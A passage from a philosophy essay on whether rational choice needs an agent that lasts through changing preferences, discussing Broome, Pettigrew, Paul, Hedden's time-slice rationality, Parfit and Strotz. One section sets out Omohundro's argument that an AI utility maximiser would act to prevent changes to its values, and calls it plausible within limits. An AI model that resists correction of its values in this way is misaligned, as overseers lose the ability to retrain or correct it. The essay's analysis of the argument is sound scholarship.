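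Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. We could instead allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Broome regards this as essentially the same condition. Maurice may distinguish his two evenings at home because refusing the mountain out of cowardice makes the evening worse. Herb has no comparable reason to distinguish his two purchases of Fiat.

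This standard has to come from outside the formal theory. The axioms only constrain how preferences fit together, so deciding whether a particular difference deserves a preference requires a judgment about what is good or worth caring about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this point against people who think that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never single ones. Without some limit on how finely outcomes are described, their requirements on combinations rule nothing out. But the limit makes some single preferences irrational, such as Herb's preference for one purchase of Fiat over another, which contradicts their view.

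James Dreier tries to avoid this result in *Rational preference* (1996) by taking the standard from the person's own attitudes. We could ask Maurice how he would rank mountaineering against an evening at home after turning down only Rome. Nobody could offer him that choice, but his answer would indicate whether he cares about what he has refused.

Filipović doubts that any such limit works. Suppose Maurice's reason is instead that he would feel silly spending the evening watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. To decide whether silliness is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes the evening worse, which depends on whether Maurice may treat the two evenings as different. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred shouldn't. Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life.

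Broome's rule seems right about the hotel, even if it has difficulties elsewhere. Having briefly held another reservation doesn't make a city room worth $100 more, so the guest can't rebut the charge of inconsistency by treating "city room" as two different outcomes. But the rule doesn't settle whether both days' preferences belong to one agent. Dreier's test has the same gap, since we would have to decide whether to ask Monday's guest or Tuesday's.

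### Something steadier underneath

Another approach is to let preferences change and look for what governs the change. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff have developed models that start with one changed preference and work out how to adjust the rest of the ranking as little as possible. A reader who comes to rank fantasy novels above crime novels may have to move science fiction as well, but should leave travel guides where they were. Grüne-Yanoff defends this partly because people have put effort into forming their preferences and need them for long-term plans. Minimal change is sensible advice for someone revising their own ranking, but it gives no reason to treat yesterday's ranking as one's own, since a new manager could revise a predecessor's priorities by the same method.

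Franz Dietrich and Christian List also propose a source for the changes. In their theory, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the person at the time, and on a fixed ordering of sets of properties, called the weighing relation. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor, physics has lots of mathematics, and biology has neither. The student's weighing relation ranks both properties together first, then the professor alone, then the mathematics alone, then neither.

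| What motivates the student | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

The student can go from preferring medicine to preferring physics while the weighing relation stays the same. Similarly, the hotel guest's motivating reason might have been the beach and not the museums on Monday, and the museums and not the beach on Tuesday. The same weighing relation would then underlie both exchanges, which seems like the sort of connection between the two days that could make the guest one agent.

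But Dietrich and List assume that the weighing relation is stable and do not explain why. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, if a student's weighing relation ranks every set that includes mathematics below the empty set, no shift of attention will make that student prefer physics to medicine. Yet people who hated mathematics sometimes come to love it, and no principle of rationality seems to forbid this. To describe them, we would have to let the weighing relation change too, and then we would want to know what governs that change. Strohmaier and Messerli also regard the weighing relation as a kind of preference, so the theory explains changes in some preferences by assuming that deeper ones are stable. Moreover, two people could have the same weighing relation, and someone could remain the same person after theirs changed.

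Strohmaier and Messerli's own model of why some preferences last separates how much someone wants a thing from how hard it is to stop them wanting it. A lover, for example, can be passionate on Friday and have moved on by Sunday. In the model, preferences change only when the intensity of an experience exceeds the commitments it would overturn. Suppose two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, but Doyle's commitment to that preference is 6 and Paris's is 8. Both then experience the death of a patient, which pushes them toward physics with an intensity of 7 on the same scale. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine.

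The paper leaves open whether a commitment is a separate mental state that protects a preference or just the preference's own durability. If it is durability, then to say that Paris's preference lasted because she was committed to it is to say only that it was the kind that lasts. If it is a separate state, that state must last too, which is the same problem that the desire for stability faced.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

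Richard Pettigrew doesn't look for a stable layer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, each with its own utilities, and recommends choosing by a weighted average. Suppose the selves rate two options as follows:

| Self | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 8 | 2 |
| Present | 3 | 6 |
| Future | 7 | 4 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past self, 0.5 for the present self and 0.3 for the future self, X wins:

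X: 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.2

Y: 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.6

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, X falls to 3.9, Y rises to 5.4, and Y wins. The selves' preferences are the same as before, so the change in result comes entirely from the weights.

Pettigrew thinks rationality alone sets few limits on the weights. He appeals instead to what would be reasonable, and gives more weight to selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present one, and some weight to past selves for the sacrifices they made. The present self has to apply these considerations, because no other self can act. This can bring back the instability the average was supposed to remove. Suppose each self, when its turn comes, gives itself a weight of 0.8 and the other two selves 0.1 each. The present self chooses Y, by 5.4 to 3.9. When the future self takes over, it favours X, by 6.7 to 4.0, and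 would pay to switch. Fixed weights would prevent this, but then each later self would have to accept weights that an earlier one had chosen.

A further problem is which selves to include. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who wants to go on travelling but expects to prefer settling down if she has a child. On their figures, travelling beats settling down by 1.6 to 1.4. They then split the future self's weight between two possible future Annes, the second of whom would love family life and rates it at 5. This raises settling down to 1.85 and makes it the better option, so Anne's decision depends on which possible selves she thinks of. Past selves raise a different difficulty, because a past Anne who actually worked hard for a degree seems to have a claim on her, but a merely possible past Anne who might have worked hard does not.

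Philosophers disagree about which selves' values should count. Krister Bykvist holds that a past preference counts only if the present self still shares it, so the past self's preferences have no independent weight. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that present and future selves are equally entitled to pursue their own values, and that the present self has more power only because it comes first. She requires the present self to protect whatever a later self would need to live by different values, rather than averaging the values of the two. For example, a teenager set on a career in athletics may train for it, but should also get an education that would support another career. Viganò counts the two selves as different agents if their core values differ, so on her view one agent owes this duty to another.

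Sorting selves into past, present and future doesn't suit everyone. Purinton (2024), in *Uncertain Abilities, Diachronic Agency, and Future Selves*, discusses people with chronic illnesses whose values shift during flare-ups and shift back afterwards. A standpoint they held in the past is often one they will hold again. Purinton suggests an overarching plan to mediate between the two standpoints, but a person has to adopt that plan while in one of them.

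Finally, the average requires a common scale. Because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, we could double the present self's figures, to 6 for X and 12 for Y, without changing any of its preferences. With the first set of weights, X would then score 6.7 and Y 7.6, which would reverse the result. Yoaav Isaacs objects to Pettigrew on this ground. He recommends that people maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities, even when this prevents a later self from getting what it wants. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Luke, who dislikes the thought that he will one day want to retire and go fishing, and saves less so that he won't be able to.

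Isaacs's rule is clear, but anyone who follows it treats their future selves much as they would treat other people. Pettigrew's rule takes account of future selves by averaging utilities, though we can apply it only if we already know whose utilities to include. The rule could help a lasting agent choose well, but it can't explain why Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest belong in the same average and the hotel clerk doesn't.

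### Choosing to have different values

Pettigrew developed part of this view in response to L. A. Paul, whose *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as becoming a parent. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned any other way, and also changes your core preferences. She argues that people who have never had a child can't know what having one would be like for them, so they can't assign it the utility that the usual calculation requires. She thinks statistics about other parents won't help, because they are too coarse and because an authentic choice requires imagining what it would be like to live through the outcome.

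Pettigrew replies that we can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown. If 40 per cent of parents who were once like you put the value of having children at 2, and 60 per cent put it at 4, your expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This again assumes that different people's figures share a scale. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli argue that the unknown may not matter. Someone might give 40 per cent of the weight to whether their partner wants a child, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood will feel like. If the partner wants a child and the options are equal on money, each option gets half the weight for money, or 0.175. Having a child then scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before the feeling is counted. Not having one scores 0.175, and would reach only 0.425 even if the feeling counted entirely against parenthood.

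Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would weight such considerations, and found that the feeling seldom had enough weight to prevent a decision. Parents and people without children gave similar weights. Paul and two colleagues answered that people may play down whatever they find hard to evaluate. Even so, Paul's claim that ordinary calculation fails for such choices looks too strong, since people often know enough to decide.

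Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life would be like, whatever it turns out to be. Strohmaier and Messerli object that someone who chooses this way isn't imagining the outcome from the inside, which Paul had required of an authentic choice. The wish for discovery is also a present preference, and a parent who no longer cares about discovery may wonder why it should have settled the matter. Better information would make Paul's first problem easier, but it wouldn't show whether to judge parenthood by the values you have before it or after it.

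In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard thinks that people usually work their way into new values over years, so it is a mistake to look for a single moment of choice. Someone who signs up for a music appreciation class may want to love symphonies while finding them dull, and may promise herself chocolate for staying awake. She knows that chocolate is a poor reason to listen, and that there is a better one she can't yet fully grasp. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they stand in for a reason the person hopes to acquire. The student doesn't yet value music enough to fully justify the effort, but Callard thinks her earlier outlook makes sense in light of the values she later acquires.

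A decision theorist could reply that the student already has a strong desire to become a music lover and takes the class as a means to that end. This is surely true of many students. Callard would call them ambitious rather than aspiring, because they already understand what they are after. The reply is weaker for someone whose idea of the goal keeps changing as she learns, because she initially assigned a utility to something she partly misunderstood.

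If later values can justify earlier efforts, as Callard holds, then a recruit who works hard to believe in a cult is justified as soon as the belief arrives. To exclude this case, we would have to say that music is worth loving and the cult is not. That standard, like Broome's justifiers, comes from outside the person's preferences. Callard does connect the old values to the new ones, because the student's effort helps to produce the later love of music, and a sudden replacement of one chooser by another would lack this connection. But a good teacher's effort also helps to produce that love, even though the teacher and the student are two agents.

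### Would an agent protect its utility function?

There is also an argument that a utility maximiser's values would tend to stay the same without any deeper layer to hold them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it about artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent judges every possible future by its present utility function, including futures in which that function has changed. In those futures it would pursue other things, which usually means less of what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who would alter a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books, which would be a disaster by the agent's present values.

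The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Suppose Monday's guest values the seaside room at 10 and the city room at 6, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of waking up with other values and changing the booking to the city room. Ignoring fees, an ordinary booking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while a booking that nobody could change would be worth 10. Monday's guest should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.6 units of utility to make the booking permanent.

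Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose utility function favours its own revision. Callard's music student may be such an agent. The argument also needs a limit, like Broome's, on what a utility function can contain. If utility functions can range over whole histories without restriction, some function assigns the highest utility to a history in which the agent's values drift every week. An agent with that function would maximise it by letting its values drift.

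Within those limits the argument is good, and it may well predict that capable agents will resist changes to their values. But it starts from an agent that already has the function and keeps it long enough to act on it. If the guest's values change overnight anyway, Tuesday's guest has just as good a reason to protect the new function as Monday's guest had to protect the old one. A series of choosers could each defend its own values until those values changed, and all of them would be doing what Omohundro describes. An agent could also protect its function by building a second machine with the same function and then shutting down, which would leave open whether the agent itself had survived.

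### How far people foresee changes in their values

People don't guard against changes they don't expect, and they seem to underestimate how much their values will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a set of studies with more than 19,000 participants. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important values such as security and achievement were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others predicted the ratings they would give ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both concerned the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than their younger counterparts predicted. The amount of change fell with age, but the gap remained.

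People may misremember their old values and exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers could check remembered changes in personality against a survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart, and the change it recorded was close to what people remembered. They had no such check for values. The older and younger participants were also different people, who had grown up in different decades.

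The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection soon after the paper appeared. Suppose you rate security at 5 today and are equally likely to rate it at 4, 5 or 6 in ten years. Your best single guess is 5, which looks like a prediction of no change, but the average size of the change will be two thirds of a point. A large group of people who all understood their prospects perfectly would produce the same kind of gap between predicted and actual change, without any illusion.

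This objection probably accounts for some of the result, but it fits another of the studies less well. The researchers asked 170 people about concert tickets. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week. Anyone who took the chance of their taste changing seriously should have offered less for the distant concert. Old bands do get worse, which might partly explain the low price for the former favourite, but today's favourites will also be ten years older.

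If people underestimate change, they will tend to fill in their future selves' utilities with their present ones. In the example of options X and Y, the future self rated X at 7 and Y at 4, while the present self rated them at 3 and 6. If the present self assumed that its own ratings would last, and used the first set of weights, it would score X at 4.0 and Y at 5.2. It would choose Y, believing that it had weighed its future self's preferences fairly, although the correct ratings would have favoured X.

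## Does rationality need an agent that lasts?

If nobody can explain what makes Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest one agent, perhaps a theory of rationality can do without the explanation. Time-slice rationality, the view whose truth Doody left open, implies that it can. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends it as two theses:

- Synchronicity: the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not depend directly on that person's attitudes at other times.
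- Impartiality: when people work out what attitudes to have, beliefs about their own past and future attitudes count in the same way as beliefs about anyone else's.

A weather forecast you read yesterday can affect what you ought to believe today, but only indirectly, through what you still remember or believe because of it. Under Impartiality, you should trust your later opinions when you expect to know more by then, just as you would trust a meteorologist. But if you expect to be drunk tonight and sure that you can drive, you shouldn't adopt that opinion now.

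One of Hedden's own examples seems to count against him. Fickle Frank is a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. At a conference, different physicists hold the same range of views at the same time. Frank looks irrational and the physicists at the conference don't, which suggests that people have to agree with their earlier selves in a way that they needn't agree with one another.

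Hedden attributes the contrast to evidence. The physicists have read and remembered different things, so they may reasonably disagree, whereas Frank's evidence was the same all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they too would have to agree. On this account, Frank's mistake is that for most of the day his evidence didn't support what he believed, and we can say so without comparing what he believed at breakfast with what he believed at lunch.

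### One traveller, two arrivals

Hedden's main argument draws on puzzles about survival. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. The copy remembers the traveller's life and even has the cut from that morning's shave. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but with a failing heart, and he talks to his replica over a screen. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book.

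A man and his replica are exactly alike, as two white billiard balls can be, but they are not one and the same man. Parfit nevertheless holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. He thinks what matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character, which can connect one person to two later people. Identity can't do that, because one person can't be the same person as each of two different people.

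In Hedden's version, a woman called Pre enters the machine in New York. It destroys her body and makes two copies, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as one of them, as both or as neither. Suppose that Pre had a credence of 0.8 that her sister's flight would be late if it was snowing in Denver, and that Lefty now learns that it is snowing there. The standard rule for changing one's credences, called conditionalization, is:

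new credence in H after learning E = old credence in H given E

Under the rule, Lefty's credence should be 0.8 if she is Pre. If she isn't, she has no old credences, and the rule lets her start from any reasonable ones. So we would have to settle the metaphysics of survival before we could tell Lefty what to think about a flight. Hedden finds this absurd, since we already know what evidence she has. He concludes that requirements of rationality shouldn't mention identity over time.

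One could rewrite the rule to refer to psychological continuity, which Lefty clearly has with Pre. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how an earlier person's credences could bind a later person to a degree. He also asks why continuity should matter, since it is no more evidence about flights than identity is.

The argument seems at least as good when applied to choices. If the hotel guest had travelled by this machine on Monday night, whoever came to the desk on Tuesday would have to decide whether the city room was worth $50. Their wishes for the week would be relevant to that decision, but it is not obvious that it would also matter whether they were strictly the same person as Monday's guest.

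Hedden's second argument starts from the idea that rationality means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective. He takes this perspective to consist of one's present mental states, so a past attitude can matter only through what remains of it. In his example, a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when you arrive. You go by the mountains, and on the way you are rightly certain of this. But once you arrive, you would have the same memory whichever way you had come, so your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. Conditionalization would keep you certain, because you have learned nothing new about the route.

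Ordinary forgetting raises the same difficulty. You may be certain today that you had cereal for breakfast, but it would be strange to still be certain in ten years, with no memory of the meal. These cases show that an old opinion can lose its authority when the grounds for it are gone. They are weaker evidence about preferences, since many people don't think a preference, such as a liking for the sea, needs grounds.

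### Losing money over time

Defenders of conditionalization argue that anyone who violates it can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Hedden's example, someone has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.75 in H given E, but will have a credence of only 0.65 in H after learning E. A bookmaker offers the first two bets before this person finds out about E, and the third only if E turns out to be true:

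| Bet | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Second | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Third | not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by the person's credences at the time. If the bookmaker adds a cent to each of the two offers, the person will take both and lose nearly $5 whatever happens.

Hedden compares the earlier and later time-slices to the two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. People usually blame the situation and don't call the pair irrational. To call the bets irrational, one has to assume that a loss divided between two time-slices is a mistake even though a loss divided between two people is not. Hedden denies this assumption, so the argument can't be used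 against him.

In his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden extends this reply to changing preferences, with a case adapted from Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The two gifts would cancel each other out. His rankings are:

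at 20: left-wing gift only > no gifts > both gifts > right-wing gift only

at 60: right-wing gift only > no gifts > both gifts > left-wing gift only

At each age he prefers to make his gift, whatever he does at the other age. If he acts on both preferences, he gives away the whole inheritance for nothing, and at both ages he thinks this is worse than keeping it. Hedden calls this pattern diachronic tragedy.

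The nobleman seems to have no way to act rationally. He ought to make the first gift, he ought to make the second, and he ought not to make both. Hedden rejects the third claim because he thinks "ought" applies only to a person's present options, which are the decisions they can make now. To argue for this, he describes a hiker at a swollen creek who could wade across but doubts it, and who would not be irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the hiker can do and believes to be fully under their control, and that what the hiker now believes and wants must settle which options they have. Deciding to try to cross can therefore be an option, but crossing can't.

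By the same standard, the young nobleman can decide to sign, but he can't yet make the decision he will face at 60. If he could bind his later self, he would sign the contract and block the second gift. Without that power, he never chooses between whole sequences, so nobody can fault him for choosing the wrong one.

This seems a fair description of his predicament. But the same reasoning also defeats the money pump argument against cyclical preferences, which many people think are irrational. To condemn those preferences, Hedden would need a separate rule about what one may prefer at a single moment.

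Anthony DiGiovanni has recently used Hedden's view to argue against dynamic consistency, the requirement that later choices fit the plan that looked best at the start. DiGiovanni calls the earlier and later person "0-you" and "1-you", and treats them as different decision-makers even when they share all their values, because they have different evidence.

The test case is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and $1 million in the other only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. Before you see the boxes, you would like to be someone who will leave the $1,000. Once you can see the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Under updateless decision theory, you should still leave the $1,000, because you should follow the policy that looked best before the evidence came in.

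DiGiovanni replies that 1-you already know what is in the boxes and can't change it. 0-you should bind 1-you to leaving the $1,000 if possible, but an intention alone doesn't bind anyone. DiGiovanni thinks that intending to go to the gym works because the later self also has reasons to exercise, such as wanting to be fit or not wanting to waste the effort already made.

In a related puzzle, a driver will take a hitchhiker stranded in the desert to the city only if the driver can tell that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that the hitchhiker would willingly set up a bomb to punish their later self for not paying, and asked why they shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. To DiGiovanni, this is like asking why your mother, who wants you to survive as much as you do, shouldn't burn $5 when a harmless driver demands it after you are safe. The comparison illustrates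 the view clearly, but it will persuade only people who already think of the hitchhiker in the city as someone other than the hitchhiker in the desert. Others will object that the hitchhiker being asked to pay got the ride, and the mother did not.

### Stability as a by-product

Hedden still has to explain why rational people don't change their minds as Frank does. His answer is a principle he calls Uniqueness, on which any total body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. There is then a single rational starting point, a probability function P, and at any time:

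credence in H = P(H given all one's present evidence)

Suppose your evidence grows from A to A and B. Your credence in H should move from P(H given A) to P(H given A and B), the same change conditionalization would produce. If you then forget B, your credence should return to P(H given A). Someone who always sets their credences by their current evidence in this way will have stable opinions whenever their evidence is stable, although no rule requires stability over time.

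Uniqueness is controversial, because jurors who have heard the same trial seem able to disagree reasonably. Hedden points out that jurors bring different memories and background knowledge, so their total evidence differs, and that a person can fall short of ideal rationality without being crazy.

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Abelard Podgorski (2016) raises a more awkward problem, about what counts as evidence. If Frank's evidence consists of his beliefs, it changes whenever he changes his mind. If it consists of what he knows, wild changes of belief can destroy that knowledge too. And if it consists only of what he is experiencing now, it is too little to support much physics. Hedden needs a kind of evidence that Frank's changes of mind can't affect, and it is not obvious that there is one.

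For preferences, consistency over time is harder to get as a by-product. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden accepts that rationality doesn't require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. He describes a trade-off: the more a theory can specify which attitudes to have, the less it needs rules about how they fit together. If either ranking of the hotel rooms is permissible, Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest were both rational, and nothing in the theory would require Tuesday's guest to keep Monday's preference.

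Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* (2015) extends Uniqueness to "ultimate" preferences, which are preferences between possible worlds specified down to the last detail. Hedden reasons that a perfectly rational being would know the correct moral theory without needing evidence, and so would be certain which of two worlds was better. In *Reasons without Humans*, James Lenman (2017) sets out this proposal and objects that human beings have no such preferences, because a complete world is too large to think about. He also finds the argument far too quick, since it is disputed whether there are any interesting moral facts that don't depend on human nature and society.

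Lenman seems right on both points. And if every rational being had the same ultimate preferences, Monday's guest would share them with the hotel clerk as well as with Tuesday's guest. So this kind of stability can't explain what makes one lasting agent, which is no problem for Hedden because he isn't trying to explain that.

Lenman also finds a tension in Hedden's use of an example from Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Hedden uses the example to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Lenman answers that the irrationality seems to lie in the change from Monday to Tuesday, and Hedden has already said that stability over time is useful, like a good memory, but not a requirement of rationality. One could reply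 that Monday's attitude is arbitrary enough on its own. But Lenman thinks we have no clear ground for calling someone irrational, however strange, if they are indifferent to Tuesday's pains even on Tuesdays.

### Reasoning takes time

Lenman sums up Hedden's advice as "Get it right, never mind how!" and tests it on Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random but, by coincidence, always believes and decides as a perfectly rational being would. She seems to meet Hedden's standard, yet hardly anyone would call her rational. Hedden could say that her beliefs match her evidence but aren't based on it, and that whether a belief is based on evidence depends on the believer's present dispositions. Professor Lucky has no disposition to follow the evidence, even though her beliefs match it.

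Podgorski thinks there is a more basic problem than the one about dispositions. He is willing to grant that the attitudes one ought to have at a moment depend only on one's mental states at that moment, but he denies that this covers everything rationality requires. In Zeno's paradox, an arrow doesn't move at any single instant, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it never moves. Similarly, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant. Podgorski proposes that some norms of rationality govern processes such as reasoning, which only happen over time.

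In one of Podgorski's examples, his friend Minnie is a liar who breaks her promises for fun, but is too superstitious to break one made on the 13th of the month. Today, the 13th, she has promised to come to his party. He starts to form the belief that she will come, but forgets the date just as he finishes. His remaining evidence supports the belief that she won't come, but to arrive at that belief on time, he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while he was reasoning. Podgorski concludes that it was rational to form the belief that she would come, even if he had known beforehand that he was about to forget the date.

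In another example, one person begins reasoning, and lightning wipes out the evidence halfway through. Elsewhere, lightning puts a second person's brain into the state that the first would have reached, and the second person finishes the reasoning. Together, the two halves contain the same series of momentary states as one normal act of reasoning, but nobody has formed a belief in response to evidence.

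In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) replied that these cases don't convince him, but that there may still be norms for reasoning. Such norms would be derivative, because a way of reasoning would count as rational only to the extent that it tended to bring people closer to meeting the requirements that apply at single moments. Similarly, checking a sum twice is a good habit because it produces correct sums.

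The reply works fairly well for the lightning case, since lightning doesn't tend to give people well-supported beliefs. It works less well for the version in which Podgorski knows that he will forget the date. Using all his evidence still seems sensible there, even though it will predictably leave him with a belief that his later evidence doesn't support. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) adds a norm for practical reasoning that requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. For example, someone who has decided on a trip in August has to choose the dates at some point.

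If Podgorski is right, some norms of rationality do extend over time, but they apply to chains of mental states in which earlier states cause later ones. This also gives him an answer to Hedden's doubts about psychological continuity, because on his account continuity consists of those causal connections, which are what the norms assess. Suppose that Pre starts a calculation in New York and Lefty finishes it in Los Angeles. We could ask whether the whole calculation was rational without deciding whether one person did it. So even norms for reasoning may require only that a process lasts, whether or not the same agent does.

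### How short can an agent be?

A time-slice in the strict sense has no duration, but it may still have a preference. A car can be travelling at 60 miles an hour at exactly noon, although this depends on where it was just before noon and just after. Hedden similarly says that whether you have a belief now depends partly on how you are at other times, but is still a fact about you now.

Decisions are more difficult, because they take time. *Prudence and Perdurance* therefore assigns agency to "agent-stages", short-lived clusters of a person's temporal parts, much like Ferrero's temporal selves. Hedden describes decisions as "instantaneous or near-instantaneous", which is perhaps true of the final settling of a question. But a guest weighing the beach against the museums has to exist for as long as the weighing takes, and some people spend months deciding whether to change careers. If the agent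 must exist for the whole deliberation, we need to know what makes the temporal parts at the start and at the end parts of one agent, which is the original question on a smaller scale. Hedden could avoid it by allowing one agent to start deliberating and another to finish, as with the calculation begun in New York. That view is consistent, but much stranger than the claim that nobody is required to keep last year's preferences.

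### Would stages have reason to care about their future?

Many philosophers think that people persist by having different parts at different times, much as a road crosses a country by having different parts in different places. This view is called perdurantism. Hedden doesn't commit himself to it, but perdurantists who treat short stages of a person as the agents face a problem that Henry Sidgwick had noticed by 1884. It isn't clear why one stage should care about a later stage of the same person any more than about somebody else.

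Suppose Jeremy, at 13, doesn't care what will happen to him at 89. Most people would say he still has some reason to look after his old age. If that reason doesn't come from his desires, it seems to come from the fact that the old man will be him. But according to perdurantism, the boy and the old man are different stages. Some philosophers conclude that perdurantism is false.

*Prudence and Perdurance* tries to find a reason for each agent-stage to care about the next in the stage's own desires. Every stage wants some things that only the next stage can bring about. If one stage wants to sit down, the next stage does the sitting. Even a pianist who cares only about playing at a royal gala in three years has to want to eat and stay alive in the meantime. So each stage has some reason to promote the wellbeing of the next.

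The paper's other argument uses the principle that you should now want what you expect to want later, unless you expect to be irrational by then or to have lost evidence. The principle is meant to prevent losses like the hotel guest's. In the paper's version, Freddie loves running but gives up 50 seconds of it to switch Wednesday's dinner from beef to kangaroo, although he expects to give up another 50 seconds the next day to switch it back.

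To show that Jeremy's earlier stages have a reason to care about his old age, the paper has to connect stages that are not adjacent. It argues that a fully informed stage would anticipate all the experiences of the next one, including that stage's own anticipation of the stage after it. Nobody wants to anticipate dreading something, so the first stage would have a reason to care about the third, and the same reasoning would extend to later stages.

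The argument from sitting down seems sound, but it gives a stage only a limited reason to care about later stages, the same sort of reason a rider has to feed a horse. *Prudence and Perdurance* concedes that such desires support only some aspects of a later stage's wellbeing, and adds that people also have personal desires. For example, someone with a dog may want to walk it themselves this evening, not just want it to get a walk. This is surely true, but a stage must already think of this evening's stage as itself to have such a desire.

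The argument from Freddie is weaker. If his stages are the agents, each gave up 50 seconds for something it preferred. Hedden's reply to the Dutch book applies here unchanged. It is hard to treat the stages as the agents and also criticise them for a loss that only the whole person suffers.

Hedden can include concern for the future among a person's present preferences. If you ought to care about your later selves, you ought to care about them now, so no extra rule about the whole series of selves is needed. But this wouldn't give Jeremy at 13 a reason to care about his old age if he didn't already have one, unless there is a single correct set of preferences and it includes that concern.

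Time-slice rationality is most convincing about belief. Its account of preferences is weaker, because it gives us no grounds to criticize the hotel guest's change of mind unless there is one right way to rank the rooms. It also has to assume which attitudes belong to one agent at a single moment. If it is true, we can work out what Monday's guest and Tuesday's guest each ought to do without knowing whether they are one agent, so nobody can argue that a lasting agent must exist because rationality requires one. That doesn't show that there is no lasting agent.

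## Can bargaining between successive selves produce one agent?

Even if the hotel guest's selves are separate choosers, they might strike a bargain that makes them one lasting agent, much as people form a business partnership by agreeing to act together because each of them gains by it. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other choosers do, would then explain the unity that decision theory assumes.

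This approach began with the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which imagines a person planning how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the coming years. Strotz asked whether this person would keep to the plan if they were free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happened. The answer depends on how they discount the future, meaning how much less weight they give to a satisfaction because it is further away.

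Suppose someone gives this year a weight of 1, next year 1/2 and the year after 1/3. In 1956, they give 1958 two thirds of the weight of 1957, and plan to divide their goods between the two years accordingly. When 1957 comes, they give 1958 only half the weight of 1957, so they want to consume more in 1957 than they had planned, although they have learned nothing new. Strotz showed that this conflict disappears in general only if the weight of a date t years away is kᵗ, for some constant k. If k is 0.9, each year has nine tenths of the weight of the year before it, whichever year one looks from.

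A person who fails to notice the conflict becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. A person who notices it can either restrict their later options or choose the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz restricted his own options by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

Strotz writes that someone who drops yesterday's plan "is a different person with a new discount function", and he compares a life to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from the family estate and then dies. Every brother cares about all of them, but not equally. The oldest may therefore set up a trust that his successors can't undo, or treat his favourites generously while he still can. The same calculations apply to the brothers and to one person over time, so we can't use them to distinguish the two.

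### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

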